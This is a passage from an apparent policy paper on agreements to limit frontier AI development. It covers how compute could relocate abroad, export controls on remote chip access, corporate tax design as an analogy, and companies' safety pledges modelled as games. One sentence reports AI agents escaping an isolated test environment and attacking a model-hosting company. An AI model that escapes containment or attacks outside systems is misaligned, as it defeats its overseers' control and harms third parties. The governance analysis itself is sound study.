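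This is weak evidence about a lasting treaty. The freeze on permits ended after eight weeks, and the grid pause had lasted less than four months by the end of November. A developer would need much longer than that to start again elsewhere. Many of the projects may also never have been serious plans. Companies had asked to connect 474 gigawatts of new demand, more than five times the Texas grid's record peak, and ERCOT excluded 373 projects from its first study of large power users.

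Long delays can lead developers to move projects. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that some have reportedly turned from Germany to Belgium because Germany's grid is overloaded. In Texas, however, developers could get around the first order more easily by generating power on site than by leaving the state. Parties to an AI agreement should therefore expect companies to use its exemptions before they move to another country.

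### Shipping chips and the Bitcoin precedent

A company that already has a working data center loses much more by moving its chips. In the Carnegie model, a 100-megawatt site with recent Nvidia chips earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. If the owner shipped the chips to an empty building and needed Epoch's 150 days to install them, it would lose nearly $1 billion in revenue, about a tenth of the site's lifetime value. Leaving the old chips where they are and sending the next order abroad would usually be cheaper. A company would have more reason to move its old chips if it was about to lose the right to use them at home.

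Bitcoin mining is the closest precedent for moving computing hardware on a large scale. Miners use specialized machines to compete to add transactions to Bitcoin's ledger, and they earn new coins roughly in proportion to their share of the network's computing power. In June 2021, China, then the largest Bitcoin-mining country, banned mining.

Bitcoin mining had begun to leave China before the ban. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that China's share of global mining power fell from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021. Miners were also used to moving within China. In the 2020 rainy season, when hydropower was cheap, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9% to 61.1%, while Xinjiang's fell from 55.1% to 9.6%.

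Global Bitcoin mining power dropped by 38% in June 2021, and recorded mining in China fell to zero. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs 2021) reports that between April and the end of August, the American share rose from 16.8% to 35.4% and Kazakhstan's from 8.2% to 18.1%. Total mining power had almost fully recovered by late December and reached a record in February 2022.

Some of the recovery came from new machines, so it does not mean that all the Chinese machines went abroad. American mining was already growing quickly. The ban also made mining elsewhere more profitable. The Bitcoin network adjusts to pay out about the same number of coins however many machines compete, so a 38% drop in mining power raises the earnings of each remaining machine by about 60%. An AI agreement could have a similar effect if members' restraint left outsiders with less competition.

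Kazakhstan soon reached the limits of its power supply. Bitcoin mining there peaked in October 2021, before power cuts and a week-long internet shutdown forced miners to stop temporarily. The government then raised taxes on mining and pursued unregistered operators. By January 2022 the country's share of global Bitcoin mining had fallen to 13.2%.

Meanwhile, China reappeared in the data. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) put China's share of mining at 22% in September 2021 and 21% in January 2022. Covert miners had spread small operations over many places, and some used off-grid electricity.

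The Centre doubted that miners could have built so many hidden sites in one month. It thought it more likely that many Chinese miners had never stopped and had used foreign internet addresses to hide their location. The data came from the addresses recorded by four mining pools, groups of miners who combine their computing power, and originally covered about 37% of the network. In August 2021, Ireland and Germany together accounted for over 9% of recorded mining, though there was little or no evidence that mining was growing in either country. The zero recorded for China that summer was therefore probably wrong, and some of the growth recorded in other countries may have been Chinese mining.

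AI training would be harder to hide and slower to move than cryptocurrency mining. Mining machines work independently, so a thousand of them produce as much in a hundred sheds as in one building. Chips that train a large model must constantly exchange results, so developers put them close together and connect them with very fast networks. Many mining machines can be cooled with fans alone, but Nvidia's newest AI servers need liquid cooling and a building designed for it.

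Miners can also switch off during a power shortage and lose only the earnings for that period. Interrupting a training run loses any work since the last saved copy and leaves the rest of an expensive cluster idle. Mining machines faced no export controls like those on advanced AI chips, so their owners could send them wherever there was electricity. Moving large AI clusters would therefore probably take longer than the six months Bitcoin took to recover, unless the destination already has suitable buildings with power.

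Some lessons carry over. Owners of expensive hardware will look for somewhere to use it, and a host's power grid limits how much hardware it can take. An inspector who relies on internet addresses may believe that an activity has stopped when its operators have only hidden it.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese AI companies have reduced their need to ship hardware by leasing data centers abroad. Two people with direct knowledge told the Financial Times that Alibaba and ByteDance were among the companies training their latest models in Southeast Asian data centers (*China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, The Irish Times, 2025). They said such training had increased steadily since April 2025, when the United States restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. The companies usually leased the data centers from non-Chinese owners, which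 American rules allowed at the time.

Some firms have gone further than renting. Asia Times reports that Chinese companies can install their own server cabinets in Southeast Asian data centers and bring large amounts of data with them. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data and planned to take the finished models home, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation described by Fortune (2025). CSIS's *Beyond the Matrix* calls this smuggling, but a data center executive told Asia Times that the controls covered shipments of chips, not the movement of data or trained models.

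Chinese law also limits the use of rented compute abroad. Companies cannot take private data out of the country, so they have to customize a model in China if the work involves a Chinese client's data. DeepSeek also trained its models in China, where it had stockpiled Nvidia chips before the export bans and was working with Huawei on Chinese chips.

In late 2025, The Information reported that DeepSeek was also using thousands of advanced Nvidia chips that smugglers had taken from Southeast Asian data centers to China, according to The Decoder. Malaysia had introduced a permit requirement in July to stop American chips from being sent on to other countries. If the report is right, companies can move chips out of a finished data center without the host country stopping them, although a large cluster contains far more chips than were reportedly moved.

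These accounts rely heavily on anonymous sources. They are good evidence that leakage happens within months, but they do not show how much training moved or what share of restricted training this replaced. It is too early to tell whether the November 2026 US rule on remote access will stop the practice or push it to other suppliers.

### Training, serving users and using several sites

Training is easier to send abroad than its size suggests because a company needs the foreign chips only until the model is finished and can then bring the weights home. If the run took 39 days, as in the earlier example with 750 H100s, an inspector who discovered the rental after two months would find the training already finished.

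A company needs chips to serve users for as long as people use its model. But it can divide this work among many smaller sites, since different groups of chips can answer different users without constantly exchanging data. The chips can also be less advanced than those used for training. Chinese companies increasingly serve users with domestic chips, even though most prefer Nvidia's for training. Losing access to foreign data centers would therefore hurt their training more than their existing services.

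If developers could also train one model across several distant sites, they would no longer need a single very large data center. But the sites would have to share what their copies of the model learn. Suppose each copy has a trillion weights, stored in 2 trillion bytes, and each training step takes 10 seconds. Sending all the weights over a connection of 100 gigabits a second takes 160 seconds. Doing this after every step would make training take 17 times as long. Once every 500 steps would add only about 3%, but the copies would diverge in between, and correcting for this could require more computation or produce a worse model.

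Training split across sites would weaken rules based on the size of a site. A developer could divide a 1-gigawatt project among 14 data centers of about 71 megawatts each, all below the 75-megawatt threshold in the Texas grid order. It could also use spare capacity in several countries, none of which had room for the whole project. Inspectors would then have to add up the computation a developer used at every site, and a state outside the agreement might refuse to give them the figures.

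### Copying the model or moving the people

A finished model is much easier to move than the chips that trained it. A model of 2 trillion bytes would fit on a few portable drives, or take about 27 minutes to send over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. Sending a copy leaves the original and the chips in place, so inspectors who counted chips would find nothing missing. The recipient still needs chips to run the copy, and many more to serve a large public or train a successor. An agreement that begins after a dangerous model exists therefore has to protect that model's weights as well as limit new training.

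Moving people takes longer than moving compute, but a data center needs few of them. Oracle, which supplies the Abilene site, has promised 1,000 long-term jobs there, while the Texas Tribune put the number needed to run it at about 100, according to Kern. The researchers who design the models can work from another country. A company that wanted to take its expertise abroad would mainly have to persuade them to move, which would be harder if the destination was dangerous. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think the war with Iran may make it harder to attract skilled workers to the Gulf.

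A company can change its legal home by moving its headquarters, without moving any chips. This helps only if the rules depend on where the company is based, and American chip controls already cover companies with a Chinese parent wherever they are located. In 2024, according to The Decoder, Washington also made the Emirati AI company G42 give up its shares in ByteDance and other Chinese firms. Otherwise G42 would have lost its supply of Nvidia chips and a planned $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft.

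## Who governs compute after it moves, and how host states compete

A company that moves its compute abroad comes under the host state's rules but may still be subject to its home state's. Rules can apply to a data center because of where it is, who runs it, whose chips it uses or where its customers live. The more of these rules still apply after a move, the less the company gains by moving.

### Four legal bases

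Under international law, a state can regulate conduct on its territory and conduct elsewhere that has substantial effects within its borders. It can also regulate its nationals, including companies, when they act abroad. States extend their reach further by attaching conditions to the goods they export and to access to their markets.

| Basis | What gives the state its hold | Example | How a developer might avoid it |
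|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | The data center stands in the state | Malaysia's permits for sending American chips on to other countries | Build or rent elsewhere |
| Nationality | The operator is based in the state | American orders to hand over data stored abroad | Use an operator from another country |
| Export conditions | The chips contain the state's technology | The US rule on remote access | Use other chips, or hide who the customer is |
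| Market access | The developer sells to people in the state | The EU's AI Act | Stay out of that market |

Several governments can therefore have a valid claim over the same data center. The United States and China both have laws that compel their companies to hand over data wherever they store it. But the host state has police who can enter the building, while a foreign government has to work through the company. According to A&O Shearman's *Geopolitics, AI, and data center development*, Microsoft has promised to go to court if anyone orders it to suspend its European cloud services, and has put only European nationals on the board of its European operations. An American order to stop a training run in Europe might meet similar resistance.

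A host can also give up part of its authority by agreement. Luxembourg and Saudi Arabia have offered to host "data embassies", cloud facilities on their soil that remain under another country's law. Members of an AI agreement could use this arrangement to inspect a data center in a state that had not joined, but a non-member could also use it to keep inspectors out of its data center in a member state.

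### How much foreign compute American companies operate

In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how far operators' nationality extends a government's reach. They searched for data center projects in 193 countries, excluding the United States, and found 775 projects in 123 of them. They used an AI search tool to find candidates and checked every entry by hand. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the facility or sold cloud services from it.

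American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these tended to be much larger and made up 48% of the investment value. Among projects that reportedly involved AI, the American share was 27% by number and 56% by value. Chinese companies operated 8% of all projects, which made up 5% of the value. Projects operated by companies from the host country made up only 11% of the value, so a government that pays for a data center at home may still depend on a foreign operator.

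The biggest gap in the data is that 36% of the investment value had no known operator. The American share could therefore be anywhere from 48%, if none of those operators were American, to 84%, if all of them were. Among projects with a known operator, it was about 75%. Investment is a rough stand-in for compute, since building costs differ between countries and the total includes planned projects that companies may never build. China publishes little about its data centers. The search ended in the third quarter of 2024, so it misses two years of rapid growth.

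Richardson and colleagues combine their result with an industry estimate that 54% of the world's data center capacity is in the United States. The share that the US government could claim some legal reach over is then

0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 ≈ 0.76

For AI the share may be higher. If 75% of high-performance AI compute is in the United States, as the Carnegie researchers estimated for 2025, and American companies operate 56% of the rest, then 89% is either in the United States or run by American companies. Washington could make a legal claim over the compute in these shares, but Richardson and colleagues expect it would have to negotiate with host governments before acting on one.

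If the United States joined an agreement, its control over American operators would help members enforce limits in states that had not joined. If it later left, the other members would lose that help, and the United States would no longer be bound by the limits itself.

### What the United States controls through its chips

Export conditions cover more AI projects than rules based on nationality do. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed chips in every AI project for which they had chip data. But for years US regulators did not treat renting out computing power as an export, so the conditions applied to the hardware and not to remote customers.

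In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to change this, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), but the Senate has not passed the bill. The Commerce Department used existing law to issue the rule that took effect on November 19. It argues that an operator who starts renting chips to a prohibited customer has made a new "transfer" of those chips, even if the chips don't move. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether existing law authorizes the whole rule, since the department had asked Congress for a new law. A court challenge could therefore narrow the rule.

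The limit applies to the total computing power a Chinese company uses across "linked" data centers, so splitting a project among connected sites does not avoid it. Chip suppliers must find out who a data center's customers are. If the data center refuses to provide enough information, the department presumes that the supplier knows of a violation. American operators are not exempt from these requirements.

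Operators that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Otherwise they face "future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The department also claims that supplying chips to a data center used mainly by a Chinese company has required a license since 2023. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that this will surprise many companies, because the earlier rule never expressly mentioned renting. Businesses that chose a location because it seemed lawful can therefore be accused of violations years later.

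The reach of American export conditions depends on developers needing American chips. *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, cites people familiar with the matter as saying that DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei chips. If that succeeds, a company could do large-scale training outside those conditions.

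### What the European Union controls through its market

The EU makes few advanced chips and hosts little AI compute, but it has a large market. Its AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based or trained the model. Companies based elsewhere must appoint a representative in the EU.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must test the model for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw a model from the market.

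A developer gains nothing under these rules by training abroad. However, the Act excludes military and national security uses, and it generally does not cover models that a company keeps for research outside the EU. An uncontrollable system could do harm before anyone tried to sell it in Europe. Market access is therefore a better basis for rules on testing and release than for limits on what companies may train.

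### When moving pays

A developer who is deciding whether to move can compare what it saves with what it risks. If it saves s a year for t years, pays m to move, and has a probability p of losing access to markets or supplies worth L, moving pays when

s × t > m + p × L

Suppose the move costs a developer 4 and saves it 2 a year for three years. With no risk of exclusion, the developer moves because the total savings of 6 exceed the cost. A 10% chance of losing 30 adds an expected cost of 3, which brings the total cost to 7, so the developer stays. Any risk above about 6.7% is enough to change the decision.

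The developer pays to move only once, but the savings continue. In the same example, with a 10% chance of exclusion, moving would be worthwhile if the rules lasted more than three and a half years. Developers therefore have more reason to leave when they expect an agreement to last, unless the risk of exclusion also grows over time. Placing only the next data center abroad might add a cost of just 1, and members would then need the risk of exclusion to be about 17% to keep it at home.

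Members can raise L by controlling something the developer needs. Nvidia has indicated that it will not sell chips to customers that rent more than half of them to Chinese companies, according to a CNBC report cited in Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers*. Lenders may also pull back. The Hindustan Times article reports that after the November rule, bankers reconsidered financing for Aolani Cloud, a Singapore company that planned to buy Nvidia chips to serve ByteDance.

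The threat has less effect on a developer that expects members to do nothing. Members' own companies may depend on the developer's models, or their chipmakers may want its orders, and either would lower p. The threat also has little effect on a developer that does not need the members' market, such as one a government funds for military work. A company that only wants to finish one model may not care about losing its chip supply afterwards.

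### Why a small host gains by staying out

Work can relocate only if a state is willing to receive it. In the earlier example of ten states, each gives up 2.5 by holding back and gains 1 from each member's restraint, so each ends up with 7.5. If an eleventh state stays out and rents data centers to the members' companies, and 30% of the restricted activity moves there, each member's benefit falls from 10 to 7 and its payoff falls to 4.5.

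The host earns, say, 5 from the new business. The extra danger affects it too, but if it has a tenth of a member's population and wealth, it might lose only 0.3, compared with 3 for each member. A small state can therefore profit from activity that harms others far more than it benefits the state. Together the members lose 30, so they would gain by paying the host any amount less than 30 to join, and the host would want at least 4.7.

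The members' companies had no reason to move to the host state until the members began to hold back. Deeper restraint sends the host more business, so the members must offer it more to join the agreement. Leakage also gives members a stronger reason to leave. With no leakage, a member gains 1.5 by leaving while the others continue. With 30% leakage, it gains 1.8, because its own restraint protects everyone less. At 75%, the members gain nothing from the agreement even if all ten keep it.

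With several possible hosts, paying one to join may only send the business to another. If two hosts could each take all of the relocated work, the members would need both to join, and either could refuse until it was paid more. Competition would also cut the hosts' profits, because each might offer developers tax breaks and cheap power until little of the 5 was left. Developers would keep most of those savings. Each host would accept less to join, but the members would have more hosts to persuade.

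Southeast Asia's experience shows both the leakage and a way to limit it. After the United States restricted chip sales to China, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review. In October 2026, before the November rule, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that overseas data centers could provide about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*.

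Malaysia had attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021. Two days after the United States announced the AI chip rule, Malaysia's trade minister said operators should comply (AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). A week later its second finance minister said the same, though Malaysia was also discussing the rule with American officials. The bank CIMB's worst-case estimate is that the rule could reduce Malaysia's 2027 economic growth by 0.19 percentage points (The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*). Malaysia would probably lose more if it could no longer buy American chips at all.

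A host that depends on the members for chips is thus in a weak position to demand payment. The Commerce Department has also reserved the right to downgrade the export status of a country that tolerates evasion, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). But Malaysia agreed to follow another state's export rule, which requires much less of it than a treaty that limited its own AI projects or let in foreign inspectors would. Malaysia also has no obvious second supplier, since Chinese companies are themselves short of chips.

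Hosts may still resent the terms. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* reports that Singapore's own operators now need American licenses for chip shipments, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google do not. If the new business goes to American operators, the host keeps less of the profit and has less to lose by switching to another supplier later.

After one route was closed, industry insiders told the Wall Street Journal that Chinese companies were exploring the use of data centers in the United States and Europe through local companies with no obvious Chinese ties. They also said that clusters big enough to train new models would be hard to find. Leakage through such companies depends on hiding the customer, so it can happen even if every host state cooperates.

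### Whether strict rules drive data centers away

Governments might weaken their own rules to compete with lenient hosts. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe AI regulation as a game in several steps. A government decides whether to regulate, and companies then comply or evade. The government can tolerate evasion or extend its enforcement abroad, and companies can respond by leaving its market. Because many governments play this game at once, they compete for investment, and companies can exploit the differences between their rules.

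The academic article *AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025) describes four possible global outcomes: countries keep different rules and tolerate some evasion, countries agree on common rules, one large market's rules spread everywhere, or countries insist on separate systems that force companies to build separate products. Lancieri and colleagues expect a mixture they call strategic fragmentation, in which governments keep control over matters such as compute and training data but cooperate where the benefit is clear. They add that countries with similar interests may form clubs.

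The framework explains why lenient rules can attract companies but does not measure how often they do. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of the January 2025 executive order that rescinded several safety requirements, which they say may invite companies to shift operations to the United States. Most frontier companies were already there, so the order mainly changed the rules for companies that had no need to move.

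Data protection law provides better evidence, and it supports the opposite conclusion. *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography* (Kässi and Lehdonvirta, 2026) tracked data center openings in 158 countries from 2010 to 2024. During that time, 71 of the countries adopted limits on sending personal data abroad at least as strict as those in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. The study compared openings before and after each country adopted its limits with openings in countries that had not yet done so or never did.

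Across all countries, a strict law was followed by 0.68 more data center openings a year, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a decrease. In economies with many consumer-facing industries, the increase was about 1.3 a year, or a third more than before. Other economies showed no measurable change. Cryptocurrency mining sites, which these laws do not affect, did not increase, so a general policy of attracting data centers is a less likely explanation. Openings in neighboring countries did not change, though this test would miss a shift between distant regions, such as from Europe to America.

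Strict data laws can attract data centers because they make it harder to process local customers' data anywhere else. A cap on training can drive them away because it restricts the work at home and leaves it legal abroad. Members could similarly require that any AI service sold to their hospitals and government offices run in a certified data center on member territory. Some operators would then build in member states to keep those customers. This would do little to keep training there, because a company can train a model far from the people who will use it.

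The study also counts sites rather than measuring their computing power, so it treats a small data center and a gigawatt campus alike. It is good evidence that strict regulation need not drive investment away, but weak evidence about where companies would train frontier models.

### When large markets export their rules

Companies sometimes apply one market's rules worldwide because making separate versions would cost more. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the Brussels effect in 2012, because the rules are so often the EU's. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of Apple, which switched its phones to USB-C chargers worldwide after the EU required them.

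Suppose a developer facing European rules can follow them everywhere at a cost of 3, make a separate European version for 5, or leave the European market and lose profits of 20. It will follow them everywhere because that costs least. If a separate version cost only 1, the developer would make one, and people outside Europe would get the unregulated model. If instead its European profits were only 2, it would leave the European market.

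Rules on testing and security are the most likely to spread. A frontier model is so expensive that companies usually train one for all markets, and a test done for Europe does not need repeating for Brazil. Rules on what a model may tell its users are less likely to spread, since a company can filter the answers differently in each country. A European cap on training might cost a developer more than the whole European market is worth, because the developer would have to give up its best model everywhere. It would then probably leave Europe or offer an older model there.

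Meta and Apple have already delayed or avoided launching some of their latest AI models in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. Lancieri and colleagues think a Brussels effect for AI is unlikely in the short to medium term, partly because governments treat AI as a matter of national security and will resist each other's rules. Their doubt is most convincing for deep limits, since a company with many European customers still has good reason to comply with moderate duties such as testing.

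Through its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, the EU also wants to triple its data center capacity within five to seven years, partly by speeding up permits. A government can compete for data centers this way without relaxing its rules on the models that companies train in them.

### A design from corporate tax

Governments faced a similar problem with companies that moved profits to low-tax countries. In October 2021, more than 130 of them agreed on a minimum tax of 15% for multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. The agreement does not require every low-tax state to cooperate, because other states may collect the tax that a low-tax state does not.

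Suppose a company earns 100 in a country that taxes it at 5%. It pays 5 there and owes another 10 to reach the 15% minimum. The host country can collect the 10 with a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the country where the parent company is based can collect it. If that country doesn't either, other countries where the group operates can divide it among themselves.

The company pays 15 in every case, so the low rate saves it nothing. If the host keeps its tax at 5%, it loses 10 in revenue to other governments. Staying out therefore costs the host money, whereas it was profitable in the data center example. Ireland, Bermuda and the United Arab Emirates have all introduced taxes that bring the rate large multinationals pay up to 15%.

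Companies can exclude some profit from the top-up tax in proportion to their payroll and physical assets in a country, at a rate that will eventually settle at 5% of each. A data center with buildings and chips worth 1,000 could then earn 50 a year free of the top-up, so host states can still use low taxes to compete for data centers.

An AI agreement could apply the same idea to safety testing. If a host did not test a model, any member state where the developer wanted to sell it could test it and charge the developer. Training in a lenient state would then save the developer nothing on testing, and the host might prefer to run the tests itself and keep the fees. The design suits tests and fees better than limits on training, because a government can collect an unpaid tax a year late with little harm, but a test after training cannot prevent a dangerous model from existing. The design also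 fails if the developer never sells anything in a member state.

The United States did not adopt the 2021 rules, though it has its own minimum tax on American companies' foreign profits. In 2025, Congress considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied the new rules to American companies. The other G7 members agreed in June to support an exemption, and Congress dropped the proposal. In January 2026, the wider group of more than 140 governments accepted a "side-by-side" arrangement. Under it, other states can no longer collect the missing tax from multinationals with an American parent, either as the home of an intermediate company or as one of the countries sharing the remainder. Host states' own top-up taxes still apply to American companies.

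The arrangement preserved the agreement, but it weakens the incentive the design relied on. If a host now repealed its top-up tax, no other foreign government could collect the 10 from an American company. The United States might collect part of it, but its tax lets companies average their foreign profits, so high taxes in one country can offset low taxes in another. Hosts still have reasons to keep their top-up taxes, because the taxes raise revenue and companies from other countries would otherwise owe the money elsewhere. It is too early to tell whether hosts will start to undercut each other for American investment, and the governments plan to review the exemption by 2029.

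Exempting American companies would damage an agreement on frontier AI much more than it has damaged the global minimum tax. The tax still covers thousands of large companies based elsewhere, but few companies outside the United States and China can build a frontier system.

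## Agreements among firms

So few companies can build frontier AI systems that they could agree on limits among themselves without waiting for a treaty. Besides moving abroad, they would have several ways out that states lack. A company can rewrite its own pledge at any time, whereas a state needs the other parties' consent to change a treaty's terms. New companies can enter the industry without having promised anything. Researchers can resign and investors can sell their shares if they think a company is too careless or too slow. Competition law, which does not bind states making treaties, may also prohibit the companies from making an agreement at all.

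### Pledges that companies can rewrite

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit of February 2025. Each company would set its own thresholds for intolerable risk, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. Four more companies signed later. By mid-2025 about 12 of the 20 had published a framework, and xAI's was still a draft. The others faced no penalty, because the commitments contained none. A company could also comply by setting thresholds that it never expected to reach.

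Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defended loose first versions of such frameworks, comparing them to an early product that a company releases, finds faults in and improves. Karnofsky, who has since joined Anthropic, thought that waiting for mature standards could take decades. But the freedom to revise a promise also lets a company drop it when it becomes expensive.

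In April 2025 OpenAI added an escape provision to its framework, allowing it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions.

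In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, and under its new policy it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In a close race no company has such a lead, so none would pause under a rule like this. In the race model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, close rivals also have the strongest reason to cut corners on safety.

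Four months later, Anthropic's research institute offered a different condition. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that the company expected to slow down or pause for a time if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner". This was an expectation rather than a commitment, and it depends on verification systems that nobody has built yet.

### What the companies promised in autumn 2026

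During a test in July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On September 12, Dario Amodei cited the attack in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower progress but not a halt. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes the essay's three steps: AI companies would give outside evaluators permanent access to their systems, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits, and governments would then seek an agreement that included non-democratic states.

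The limits in the middle step could apply to training compute or to the use of AI to improve AI. They could also be checkpoints. For example, a company whose model could break into software on its own at a certain success rate would have to pass agreed safety tests before developing it further.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

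On September 29, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the terms quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, each company promises internal controls, a team to check them, an independent outside evaluator and a board committee to oversee the work. The accord does not limit what anyone may train. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized it as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, and the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

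| Pledge | What it binds the company to do | Who checks | What leaving costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Publish a framework and respect its own thresholds | Nobody with formal authority | Criticism |
| OpenAI's framework, 2025 | Keep its safeguards unless a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones | OpenAI | A public announcement |
| Anthropic's statement on pausing, June 2026 | Nothing until rivals verifiably pause | Nobody yet | Nothing yet |
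| Evaluator pledges, September 2026 | Give outsiders access like an employee's | The evaluators, within the access they get | Public complaints from evaluators and staff |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Run internal controls and have outsiders assess them | Evaluators who work with each company | Possible political trouble, no legal penalty |

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI in carrying out the evaluator pledge. On October 15, the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving such access to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received office space and access to internal tools. METR could publish without approval, subject to "limited redactions".

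Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because this evidence could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say which of them relied on redacted evidence. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment, which is better than trusting Anthropic's but much worse than seeing the evidence themselves.

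On November 16, OpenAI named four organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of them seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the field has no standards for such work yet and that the company expects to deepen the arrangement.

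Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that OpenAI's arrangement for embedding evaluators plausibly satisfies the White House accord but not Altman's earlier promise. OpenAI's announcement cited the accord and left out the promise. A shallow joint agreement can thus make it easier for a company to retreat from a deeper individual pledge, because the company can truthfully say that it is honoring the agreement.

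Staff can also act as a check on a company, though they can lose their jobs for doing so. In October OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. Amodei's strategy, which he calls a "Race to the Top", also relies on staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. If enough recruits care, a company that drops such a practice loses talent to its rivals.

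In this second essay, published on November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. The company will also wait 14 days after finishing any model that advances the frontier before using it to develop more capable ones. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research runs continue during the delay, and that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far AI may surpass humans.

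Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the original date or judge whether the work is finished. However, the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its November stock market listing, which is some evidence that the delay is real, because a false statement there carries legal risk. The prospectus also warned that safety measures could slow Anthropic down relative to its competitors. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of whether investors will tolerate longer delays.

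### When a promise depends on rivals

A company that slows down alone bears the cost and loses customers as well. Suppose that slowing costs each of five companies 2, and that each also loses 1 in business to every rival that carries on. Each company that slows gives all five a safety benefit worth 1. If k companies slow down, each of them gets

k − 2 − (5 − k) = 2k − 7

and each company that carries on gets 2k, half of it from safety and half from customers it has won.

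| Companies that slow down | Payoff to each of them | Payoff to each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −5 | 2 |
| 2 | −3 | 4 |
| 3 | −1 | 6 |
| 4 | 1 | 8 |
| 5 | 3 | – |

A company that pledges unconditionally to slow down could lose 5. A pledge to slow down only if all five companies do removes that risk, because each company gets 3 if everyone joins and 0 otherwise. It also prevents free riding, since a company that refuses gets 0 too. All five should therefore sign if they share these payoffs.

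The companies may disagree about how dangerous AI is. One that thought AI was safe would expect only the loss of 2 and refuse to agree, which would release the other four from their commitments. Tech Trenches called Anthropic's June statement "a pledge that never has to be kept" for this reason. The condition that every frontier company agree also becomes harder to meet as more companies reach the frontier.

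A pledge could instead take effect once four of the five companies had joined. Each signatory would then get at least 1, and a single skeptic could not stop the rest. A lower threshold would not work, because three companies would each lose 1 by going ahead. But a company that expects the other four to sign would get 8 by staying out and only 3 by joining, so willing companies might also wait, like the outsiders in Barrett's model of stable coalitions.

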